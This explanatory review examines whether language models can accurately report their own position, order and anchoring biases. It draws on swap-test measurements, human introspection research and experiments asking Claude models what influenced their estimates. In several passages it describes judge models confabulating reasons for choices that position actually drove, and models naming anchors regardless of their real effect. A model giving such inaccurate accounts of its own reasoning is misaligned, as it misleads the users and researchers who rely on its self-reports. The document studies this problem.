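# Can language models accurately report their own position and order biases?

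## What order bias is and how a report of it can be scored

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. People use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, to make choices, such as which of two summaries is better, which applicant to interview, or which diagnosis fits a patient's record. A model that compares or grades texts is called a judge model, and researchers rely on judge models to rank other AI systems. The options have to appear in some order, and that order often changes the choice. An order effect is any change in an answer caused only by reordering the same material. Position bias is a narrower term for the tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list, regardless of its content.

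A user can also ask a model whether the order of two texts affected its verdict. The model's reply is a self-report, which is a statement about what influences its own answers. An experimenter can check the report by reversing the order and seeing whether the verdict changes. Scoring the report is difficult because a model can give a true answer without knowing anything about itself.

### Position, label, primacy and anchor

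A short prompt is enough to show position bias: "Here are two summaries of one article. Which is better, the first or the second?" Suppose the model picks the first. The experimenter swaps the summaries and asks again, and the model again picks the first. It has now preferred each summary to the other, and only the position of its choice stayed the same.

Options usually carry labels too, and when "A" always comes first, a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for first place. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, separated the two by asking models to pick among four meaningless codes, ZK, MP, RV and QT, in changing orders. A version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever RV stood, while Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses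 of Large Language Models*, put US census questions to 43 models and found a substantial bias towards the letter A in all of them, which remained when they randomised the position of the "A" option. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, found a position bias in a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which had to choose the best of three or four images. It chose the first image in 48.8% of calls, where chance would give 27.8%, and in 51.8% when arbitrary codes replaced the letters. A model that reports "I tend to pick A" could be describing either bias, so checking the report requires a design that varies labels and positions separately.

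Order can also matter inside a single description. A primacy effect gives extra weight to what comes first, and a recency effect gives it to what comes last. To test for these effects, an experimenter might ask a model to "Rate this applicant from 1 to 5: generous, reliable, humorous, shrewd, unpopular, unsociable," then move the three unflattering words to the front and ask for a fresh rating. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, ran 200 such pairs on three commercial models, adapting Solomon Asch's 1946 study of how people form impressions. When the models saw both versions side by side, GPT-4o preferred the applicant with the good traits first in 65.5% of pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had no preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always declined to choose, for reasons such as that the two applicants had the same characteristics in a different order. When the models rated one applicant at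 a time, the direction reversed. Gemini gave the higher score to the version with the bad traits first in 59% of pairs and to the other version in 1.5%. Claude also favored the version with the bad traits first, by 17.5% to 5%, although it had declined to choose between the same applicants when it saw them together.

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to shift toward a number seen earlier. A typical prompt reads: "A random-number generator produced 900. Is this river longer or shorter than 900 km? Now estimate its length." Much of the evidence on self-report comes from anchoring research, but it applies only partly to order bias, because an anchor is a phrase in the prompt that a model can point to, whereas swapping two options neither adds nor removes a phrase.

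### The swap test

The swap test gives a model the same comparison in both orders to see whether its choice depends on the content or the position. The flip rate is the share of items on which the model chooses different content when the order changes. Suppose a judge model compares 200 pairs of texts in both orders, making 400 judgments, and its choice flips on 90 pairs. On 70 of those pairs it chooses the first text both times, and on the other 20 it chooses the second text both times.

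| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Wins for the first slot | Wins for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text both times | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| First slot both times | 70 | 140 | 0 |
| Second slot both times | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 250 | 150 |

The flip rate, which measures how often swapping the order changes the verdict, is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The first slot's win rate, which measures how far the judgments favor that slot, is 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. If the 90 flips had split evenly, with 45 favoring each slot, the first slot would have won exactly half the judgments, but the flip rate would still have been 45%. Real judges come close to this. The larger 8B version of the model that Seo tested chose the first image in 27.3% of calls, about the chance rate, yet changed its choice on 43.0% of prompts when the order changed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of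 judge models, found that judges chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second on 4.2%, and that only 64.8% of verdicts survived the swap. A model may therefore be right to say "I have no preference for the first option" but badly wrong to say that order does not affect its verdicts.

Suppose the model in the worked example adds "order did not matter" to every verdict. This is true of the 110 pairs that did not flip, so the model is right 55% of the time. It would get the same score with no information about itself.

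A flip also does not prove that order changed the verdict. Many models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a judge's verdict may change between two calls even when the order stays the same. Suppose a judge ignores position and chooses the better text with probability p on each call. The chance that its two verdicts disagree is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.66 that is 45%, which matches the flip rate in the worked example without any position bias. Experimenters can correct for this by also repeating the unchanged prompt and subtracting the rate of disagreement between repeats from the flip rate. For this judge both rates are 45%, so the difference is zero.

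The flip rate from independent noise, 2p(1 − p), is never more than one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use this limit to interpret their results in *Who Judges Matters*. Across four older open-weight model families (models whose files anyone can download), judgments reversed in 55.4% of swapped pairs, and the rate for Gemma 2 was 78.8%, which independent noise cannot produce. A flip rate below 50% cannot by itself distinguish order bias from noise, but the direction of the flips helps. Independent noise should produce about as many flips favoring the first slot as the second, so 90 flips should split about 45 to 45. A split of 70 to 20 is more than five standard deviations from that.

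When researchers have repeated identical requests, random variation has usually explained the smaller part of the changes seen after reordering. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found judgments highly consistent across repetitions and concluded that chance does not explain position bias. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares political statements in pairs, identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the statements flipped 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another. Subtracting the 1.4% that changed without a swap leaves an order effect of about seven points. Satla and Nagaraj made the same kind of comparison on 60 reasoning questions for three separate groups of models. Reordering the options changed 8.15 more answers per hundred than an exact repeat did in one group, 16.57 more in another, and 0.56 more, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the third.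 They also caution that one repeat gives the average size of the random part but doesn't show which individual changes were random, a limit that matters for self-report.

Easy questions hide order bias. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran every possible ordering of the answer options on multiple-choice exam questions and could detect position bias only where a model got roughly 60% to 95% of the questions right. Above that range, almost every answer is correct in every order, so there is little variation that could reveal a bias. Tamba concludes that a missing signal from a top model on a standard exam means "not measurable, not unbiased". Such an exam therefore can neither confirm nor refute the model's denial of bias.

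### The anchoring index

Anchoring needs a different measure, because the answer is a quantity. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asks for the same estimate once after a high anchor and once after a low one, and computes

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

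where ln is the natural logarithm, so that the index compares ratios and works for rivers and for bacteria alike. Jhang sets the anchors at one and a half times the true value and at the true value divided by one and a half. For a river of 600 km they are 900 and 400. If a model estimates 660 km after the high anchor and 540 km after the low one, the top of the fraction is ln(660/540) = 0.20, the bottom is ln(900/400) = 0.81, and the index is 0.25. A model that answers 600 both times scores 0. One that hands back the anchor scores 1.

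Jhang measured an average index of about 0.95 for the small model Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, when the prompt attributed the anchors to a random-number generator. The indices for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. A model's prior knowledge seems to account for much of this. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b general-knowledge questions and questions about invented quantities, such as figures for commodities that do not exist. The median index was exactly 0.000 in every condition for the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. The index for people is about 0.49, since an anchor pulls them part of the way even when they have some idea of the answer.

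Bose gives equal weight to two readings of an index near 1. It may show extreme bias, or it may show that the model sensibly used the anchor because the question was about something that does not exist and no other information was available. Bose tested one model on this task and had no questions of intermediate difficulty, so both readings remain possible. This matters for scoring self-reports, because "I relied on the number in the prompt" can be a true statement about an influence without being an admission of error. Relying on order is rarely sensible in the same way, because first place carries no information about quality unless the prompt says that the list is ranked.

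### How large the effects are, and which way they point

In April, Lech Mazur (2026) announced a position-bias benchmark in which judge models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. Among pairs with a decisive verdict, the median model changed its choice of story 45% of the time when the order was swapped. The worst, GPT-5.4, did so 66% of the time, more than independent noise could produce. The benchmark is deliberately hard because the stories are nearly identical, so its rates are weak evidence about pairs in which one text is plainly better.

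Summaries of equal length give similar figures. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper science articles and required them to pick one each time. Flip rates ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The direction of DeepSeek-V3.1's bias depended on the layout. When the two summaries came before the article, it chose the second slot in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first. When the article came first, it chose the first slot in both orders 52 times as often as the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Asking DeepSeek-V3.1 whether it prefers the first or the second text therefore has no correct answer unless the question specifies the layout.

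In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models lists of 5 to 160 options and found that the models favored early options more strongly as the lists grew longer. The correct answer was equally likely to appear anywhere in the list. But with 160 options on a medical diagnosis task, Llama-3.1-8B chose 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list and 1% from the last fifth. The larger Qwen3-30B chose 46% and 9%. The models still favored early options when the list was numbered backwards, so a preference for small numbers alone can't explain the bias.

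Other judges favor the later response. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on the same collection of summaries. In the comparisons where order changed its verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times in 794 cases and the first slot both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second slot, by 273 to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such comparisons and a milder preference for the second slot, 68 to 38. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that several DeepSeek models preferred the last option when judging pairs of responses labeled with human preferences. On one such dataset, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human choice 93% of the time when the preferred response came last and 39% when it came first. On mathematics questions with ten options, however, it did better when the correct answer came first, 62% against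 50%. Order barely affected the mathematics results of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

Some models show almost no lean. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first slot's share of wins departs from one half for 21 judges, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. (The judge in the worked example would score 0.125.) Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a low score shows that a judge favors neither slot overall, but not that its verdicts stay the same when the order changes. Satla and Nagaraj checked 711 combinations of model, task and label set, and found that models chose the first option unusually often in 266 of them and unusually rarely in 211.

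A stock statement such as "language models tend to favour the first option" therefore cannot be right for all models. It fits Grok 3 choosing among codes and Llama choosing from a long list. For Claude Haiku 4.5 judging summaries, it is wrong by a factor of several hundred, and for DeepSeek-V3, whether it is true depends on the task. Even a description of a single model may not hold from one study to the next. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* has a documented tendency to favour the first option, but it favoured the second in one of the two studies.

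### What a report claims

People ask models several different things under the heading of bias, and each kind of report needs its own test.

| Kind of report | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| A general statement about oneself | "I tend to favour the first of two texts." | Over many swapped pairs on a stated task, the first slot wins more than half the judgments. |
| What could have influenced this answer | "The order may have affected my choice." | Over repeated runs of this pair, the chance of choosing a text depends on its place. |
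| What did influence this answer | "I chose this text because it came first." | The model would have been less likely to choose the text in second place, and that difference accounts for this choice. |
| What one would answer in another order | "With the texts swapped I would still choose the essay on rivers." | Somebody swaps the texts and the model chooses the essay on rivers. |

If a model reports after every answer that the order may have affected its choice, the report is nearly impossible to refute. Such reports are informative only if the model makes them more often, or with more confidence, for pairs where the order does affect its choice.

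Claims about what influenced a particular answer are the hardest to score. Suppose a model chooses the essay on rivers with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Order affects the model's choices, but a single swap test would still show the same essay winning both times in 58% of cases (0.9 × 0.6 for the essay on rivers, plus 0.1 × 0.4 for its rival). In those cases, an experimenter with only that test would mark "order affected me" as false. Several runs in each order would reveal the 30-point difference, but not whether order changed this particular verdict, because the model might have chosen the essay on rivers anyway. A prediction about another order is easier to score because the result can be observed, although random variation limits how often even a well-informed model can get it right.

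Confabulation is also most likely when a model explains a single choice. A confabulated explanation sounds sincere but is built from what is plausible, not from what caused the behaviour. A judge that praises the first text for its clarity, and then praises the other text for its clarity when that one comes first, has probably confabulated at least once. Satla and Nagaraj give examples involving labels, in which some models justified their choice of code by reading a meaning into it, although they had been told in the prompt that the codes had none.

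### Four ways of being right

A true report may come from privileged access, meaning information about itself that a system can use and an equally informed outsider cannot. Judge models at least contain information that could support such access, since *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predicted flips from a judge's internal activity during one order alone. Whether a model's reports draw on this information is a separate question. In an ordinary conversation, the model sees only one order, so it can't compare its answers and has to infer the effect of order or detect it from its own internal state.

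A model can infer a possible bias from the visible text. It may notice that two summaries are almost the same and guess that order could have decided between them, or see a random number in the prompt and suspect an anchor. An outside observer, whether a person or another model, can do this equally well with the same prompt and answer. Similarity between the options is only a weak clue to order bias. When Zarei and colleagues scored the similarity of the summaries in each pair, the average was 0.876 for pairs on which a judge flipped and 0.868 for pairs it ranked consistently. Seo found that the small image judge changed its choice on 62.8% of prompts where human raters saw little difference between the images and on 53.6% where they saw the most.

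A model's report of position bias can also come from public knowledge about language models. Researchers have published on position bias for years, and a model trained on their papers can report that models like itself favour certain positions. This will often be true, but a model with no bias could report the same thing and would have no means of noticing that it was wrong. Models whose bias runs against the common description are therefore better test subjects. If Claude Haiku 4.5 reports a pull towards the second summary, it cannot have taken that answer from the common claim that models favour first options.

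Finally, a model can often be right by always giving the more common answer. Always saying "order did not matter" would be 55% accurate in the worked example and about 91% accurate for a model that flips on 8.8% of pairs, so accuracy alone overstates how well any model with a small bias reports it. It is fairer to score flipped and unflipped pairs separately. Suppose the model in the worked example had said "order mattered" on 60 of its 90 flipped pairs and on 22 of the 110 others. Its accuracy would be 74%, and it would have said "order mattered" on 67% of the flipped pairs and 20% of the rest, a gap of 47 points. Giving the same answer every time would produce a gap of zero. The 47-point gap would show that the reports carry information about individual cases. To show that this information is privileged, the model would also have to beat an outside observer who had the same prompts and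 answers and knew the model's usual flip rate and direction.

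## What people can report about order, anchors and their own bias

Psychologists have long compared people's explanations of their own choices with the guesses of outsiders. Much of that work goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. One of their experiments, which came about by accident, concerns position effects.

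### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson tried and failed to vary the smell of some garments, but noticed that the garments' positions in the row affected people's judgments. They were running what looked like a consumer survey in shops. In one version, 378 passers-by judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which article was the best quality and then explained the choice.

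In both versions, people chose the right-most article more often than chance would predict. With the stockings, they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson give only this ratio, but *Choice Blindness*, a post on the blog Everyday Psych, puts the right-most pair's share at 40%, rather than the 25% expected by chance. If so, the left-most pair got slightly more than 10% of the choices, and the two middle pairs together got about half.

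People said they chose the stockings for their quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

Many of those denials must have been wrong, but we can't tell which from the experiment. About 21 of the 52 people (40 per cent) chose the right-most pair, and chance would give 13, so position must have led at least eight or so to choose it. Someone who chose the left-most pair and denied any effect of position may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have said no to avoid looking foolish.

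The direction of the effect varies in people, as it does in models. In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani note that earlier work reported a preference sometimes for the middle and sometimes for the right. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues found a large primacy effect when people tasted two to five wines in sequence.

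### Observers who guessed the same influences

In the word-association study, Nisbett and Wilson tested the effect of a planted cue instead of order. They had 81 male students memorise a list of word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. They expected "ocean-moon" to bring the brand name Tide to mind. All eight pairs made the expected answer more common, raising its average frequency from 10% to 20%.

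Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned a pair as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

To see whether that third had noticed anything, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number they estimated the pair had influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 students who learned the pair answer "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 who did not. The pair then accounts for about ten answers, so if 15 students report an influence, the ratio is 150%. The real ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence even though there was one, and for others, far more students reported an influence than the pair could have affected.

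Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to other people and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports, but both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. This suggests that both groups relied on the same ideas about what brings a word to mind. But because both groups were inaccurate, their similar performance is weak evidence about situations in which accurate reports are possible.

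In the same article, Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that included both situations. Women read a long application for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during the interview, had been in a car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application predicted the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts.

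| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about what affected their judgments of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Most people know that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent, but fewer know that readers tend to be kinder to someone they are about to meet.

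Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by asking what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with everyone around them. The explanation is correct when the theory happens to fit the case, so a correct report is not enough to show awareness. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's prediction from a general description, which is close to the test for privileged access.

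Their theory also implies that people will be "particularly blind" to order, position, contrast and many kinds of anchoring, an idea they credit to the psychologist Amos Tversky. A stocking's position on a table, unlike its weave, doesn't seem like a good reason for liking it. The theory further predicts that people will report plausible influences that had no effect. In the four experiments that Wilson and Nisbett wrote up more fully in 1978, people denied substantial influences and reported negligible ones. For instance, 55% of students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect.

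A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier suggests a way to expose such plausible stories. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to make one cord swing, and people often found it within 45 seconds of Maier casually setting a cord in motion. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third credited this hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not. A decoy like this can show whether a person who names the right cause would have named any plausible cause.

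### Was position really the cause?

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the interviewers had asked the shoppers about the wrong thing. Newell and Shanks (2014) restate the argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. The shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett confirmed. If each shopper followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this pair", they would always choose the right-most pair, because the stockings were identical. The immediate cause of the choice would be a comparison of quality, and position would matter only because it decides which pair comes last. On this view, the shoppers were correct to name quality and to deny that position had influenced them.

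A less rigid version of the rule comes close to the observed ratio. Suppose that a shopper compares the favourite so far with the next pair and, because they are identical, is equally likely to prefer either. The right-most pair is compared only once, so the shopper chooses it half the time. The shopper chooses the left-most pair only after preferring it three times in a row, which happens one time in eight. The ratio is then four to one without any preference for the right-hand side, although the right-most pair's 50% share is somewhat above the reported 40%.

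The objection succeeds against the claim that the shoppers invented their reasons, because "I took the one that seemed best" may be a fair description of what they did. It defends their denials less well. In this version, moving a pair from first place to last raises its chance of winning from one in eight to one in two, so "position made no difference" is still false. Newell and Shanks compare the shoppers to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, and say it would be odd to call her unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. The order of the viewings may still have decided which apartment she took, even though the name of the day was irrelevant. A swap test measures this dependence on order, whatever mental steps produce it.

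A philosopher who commented on the article by Newell and Shanks asked why, if the shoppers were following a sequential rule, none of them said so. The commentator answers that identical stockings invite confabulation, because people have no good reason for preferring any pair, so they can't find one by introspection and guess instead. On this view, the case is a poor test of introspection. The point applies equally to tests in which judge models choose between nearly identical texts. It applies less well to the nightgowns, which did differ and still produced a position effect that nobody mentioned.

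Philosophers still argue about the stocking study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. If so, the study is poor evidence against introspection in general. But a user who asks whether order affected a verdict is asking about a cause, which is the kind of question the shoppers got wrong.

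Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim, that people know no more about their own choices than observers do, has held up less well. Smith and Miller reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. The table above should be read with caution because it compares group averages over only five facts, which would hide a reader who was unusual and knew it. Newell and Shanks also cite three later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence, but think that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is for unconscious influence.

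For a long time, comparisons with observers did not settle the matter. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that the debate stalled because researchers could not separate the many things that shape a report. Johansson's group instead turned to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected.

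The finding about position has held up better than the general theory. Position affected the shoppers' choices, but they didn't mention it and denied its influence when asked. We don't know whether they were aware of comparing the pairs in sequence, because nobody asked them.

### Whether people notice an anchor

Nisbett and Wilson also report an unpublished study of anchoring by Eugene Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky. Sixty students estimated how the average student had behaved in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This anchor had a huge effect on some estimates and none on others, but when asked, the students said they had relied on it moderately in every case.

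"Moderate" was thus about right for some estimates and badly wrong for others, and nobody could tell from the reports which were which. The anchor in this study was one person's behaviour, which is slight evidence about the average, so using it was not necessarily a mistake.

Wilson, Houston, Etling and Brekke (1996) studied less informative numbers, which people had merely paid attention to without comparing them with the quantity they were estimating. They concluded that these numbers affected people's estimates without their intending or noticing it, and that the effect was hard to avoid even after a warning. Knowing that anchors influence estimates in general evidently does not let a person notice or remove the influence of a particular one.

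Reports about order may be worse still, since order gives people no such number to point to, but neither study tested that.

### The bias blind spot

People can also report how prone they are to a bias in general. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) gave people short descriptions of biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. People rated how susceptible they were to each bias, and how susceptible the average American, their classmates, or fellow travellers at an airport were. They rated themselves as less biased than the others. Later researchers have repeatedly replicated this effect, called the bias blind spot.

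The usual explanation is that people judge themselves and others by different evidence. Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) asked participants how they had arrived at their ratings. People relied more on searching their own thoughts for signs of the bias when judging themselves, and more on how people in general behave when judging others. If people are not conscious of a bias, they find no sign of it in their thoughts and take that as evidence that they are unbiased. Position bias would fit this explanation well, since a shopper is unlikely to find a thought such as "I want the one on the right".

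*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation against two others in experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases. One alternative is that people with a large blind spot really are less biased, so their ratings are partly justified. Earlier evidence for this was mixed. In 2012, Richard West and colleagues found that people who did better on measures of cognitive ability had larger blind spots, but that the size of the blind spot was generally unrelated to performance on tests of actual bias. They included anchoring in these tests, and people who considered themselves unusually resistant to it were generally not the ones who resisted it best.

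The other possible explanation is that the experiment itself produces the difference. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias and then rate the average person on it. If they believe what they read, they should give a high rating, but they could still rate themselves anywhere on the scale. Mandel and colleagues therefore predicted that self-ratings would vary more than ratings of others, and that more people would rate others above the midpoint than would rate themselves above it.

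Both predictions held in the first experiment, where 653 people used a scale from 1 to 7. On average, people rated themselves 4.20 and the average respondent 4.73. Self-ratings varied more, and 49.6% of people had an average self-rating above the midpoint, while 74.4% gave others an average rating above it. Across the two experiments, Mandel and colleagues found the most support for this conversational explanation. That finding casts doubt on whether the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge.

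These results do not rule out a real blind spot. If people rate others as more biased than themselves, for whatever reason, more of their ratings of others will fall above the midpoint. Self-ratings could vary more because people know more about themselves than about an average stranger. The conversational explanation is still a reason to be careful with wording, because an experimenter who says that most people have a bias and then asks about other people has already given part of the answer.

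The 14 biases in the first experiment were mostly social ones, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, which people may want to deny. None was a position or order effect. People have little reason to be ashamed of preferring the stockings on the right, so shame probably doesn't explain the shoppers' denials.

### When people's reports are accurate

The strongest evidence that people can explain their choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's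 choices.

The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. For the homes, 147 decision researchers and others in the field had predicted 0.44. About half of the people choosing homes had in effect used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

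Participants also reported how they had chosen, for example whether they had relied on a single attribute or simply counted the attributes on which each option was better. Between 35% and 47% identified the exact combination of shortcuts that best fitted their choices, compared with 17% expected from guessing. More than half therefore got some part of their method wrong.

Morris and colleagues then showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' reported weights had a lower average correlation with the fitted weights than the participants' did, by about 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This comparison is much stronger than Nisbett and Wilson's because the observers saw every choice and had an incentive to study them, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's observers had only a general description to work from.

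The participants' advantage may not come from introspection alone. Someone who already knows "I would hate a small home" could report a large weight on size without noticing anything while choosing. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. As a better test, they suggest altering people's choices with a subtle visual cue whose effect people could not have predicted, then checking whether they can report the change. Position could serve as such a cue, but in these studies the order of the two homes was random and participants were not asked about it.

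How accurately people report what influenced them also depends on how they are asked. Newell and Shanks argue that questions about awareness should come soon after the choice, concern what actually drove it, and give people the same prompts they had while choosing. When 13 stockbrokers rated the importance of the factors in their decisions, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real weights. Clare Harries and colleagues (2000) used an easier format with doctors who had made prescription decisions for 130 imaginary patients ten months earlier. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts showing the weights behind different doctors' decisions, including their own, and picked the three that looked most familiar as descriptions of their own decisions. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. So people may recognise a pattern in their choices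 that they cannot describe unprompted.

People consider size and plot good reasons, so these results fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report plausible influences best. A recent experiment is harder to reconcile with that view, because people reported being swayed by something they knew to be useless. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) asked people to guess whether red or blue was the correct colour on each round. Participants first saw six red or blue squares, each from a source with a stated reliability. The instructions explained that a source with 50% reliability was no better than a coin flip.

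People leaned towards the colours of these useless squares anyway. In the two experiments that asked for reports, with 32 people each, they chose as if the useless sources were right about 60% of the time. After each guess, they rated how squares of one reliability level had influenced it. They reported more influence from the useless squares when more of those squares matched their guess.

This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that people who knew about such an influence would correct for it. Ota and colleagues suggest that people may have used the useless squares to break ties, which would have done them little harm.

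The ratings are weaker evidence of introspection, because people could produce them by counting how often their guesses matched the squares. The positive end of the scale was labelled "I responded according to the colour the squares indicated", which anyone who saw the squares and the guesses could have judged. It would be better evidence of self-knowledge if the people most swayed by the useless squares also reported the most influence. Ota and colleagues found such a relationship in the experiment where the other sources were usually wrong, but not in the one where they were usually right.

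People's reports are therefore most accurate when the influence is a visible, named feature, when they have made many similar choices, and when the question asks about that feature directly. It helps if the feature is a respectable reason for a choice, but this does not seem essential, since people admitted to following the useless squares. The shoppers denied that position affected them, even though they could see the row of stockings and were asked about position directly. But they had made only one choice, and position was not labeled as a source of influence.

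Ota and colleagues came close to testing whether people do better under more favourable conditions. Their participants also showed a recency effect, giving the last square about 27% more weight than the first in the experiments with ratings. But the questions were about squares of a given reliability, not squares in a given position, so it is still unknown whether people knew that the later squares had counted for more.

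## Asking models directly whether a bias affected them

Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers asked shoppers whether position could have affected their choice, and almost everyone said no. Abdul Abdi (2026), in *The Self-Report Inversion*, planted misleading numbers in estimation problems and asked two Claude models a similar question. Unlike the shoppers, the models nearly always named the number as something that could bias their estimate, but they rarely named it as something that did. The experiment concerns anchoring rather than order, but it is still useful for judging self-reports about order because Abdi also measured whether each estimate had moved.

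### "Could bias" and "did change"

Abdi used 30 problems about real quantities, such as the length of the Nile. The anchored version of each problem added a sentence such as "Some sources estimate the population of Senegal at 54 million", with a figure about three times the true one or about a third of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered every problem five times without the anchor and five times with it. For each of the 60 combinations of problem and model, Abdi compared the median estimates and counted the anchor as effective if the median moved at least 15% towards it. For example, if a model's median for Senegal was 18 million without the anchor, the anchor had to raise it to at least 20.7 million. Only 8 of the 60 combinations met this standard.

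In other calls, the models also had to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" their estimate. They wrote the list before the estimate in 180 trials and after it in another 180. A separate call to Claude Haiku checked whether each list named the anchor, and judged that all 180 lists written before the estimate did, as did 179 of the 180 written after it.

The models therefore named the anchor just as reliably when it had no measurable effect as when it had a large one. Their answers can still be true, because someone who knows the length of the Nile can ignore a wrong figure and truthfully say that it could bias an estimate. On a stricter reading, "could bias your estimate" is true only if the anchor affects that particular model, but the instruction did not require that reading.

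Other "could" questions have the same weakness. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked how it might be wrong, pointed out the social bias in word associations it had just produced, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT can recognise its own biases. But the associations were visible in the conversation, and any reader who knows common stereotypes could have spotted the bias. The answer would be better evidence of self-knowledge if ChatGPT admitted to bias only when its associations were biased.

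Abdi then changed the instruction to ask the models to list only what "actually changed" their estimate, compared with what they would have answered without it. The models listed the anchor in 16 of 180 trials (8.9%) when the list came first and in 9 of 180 (5.0%) when it came last.

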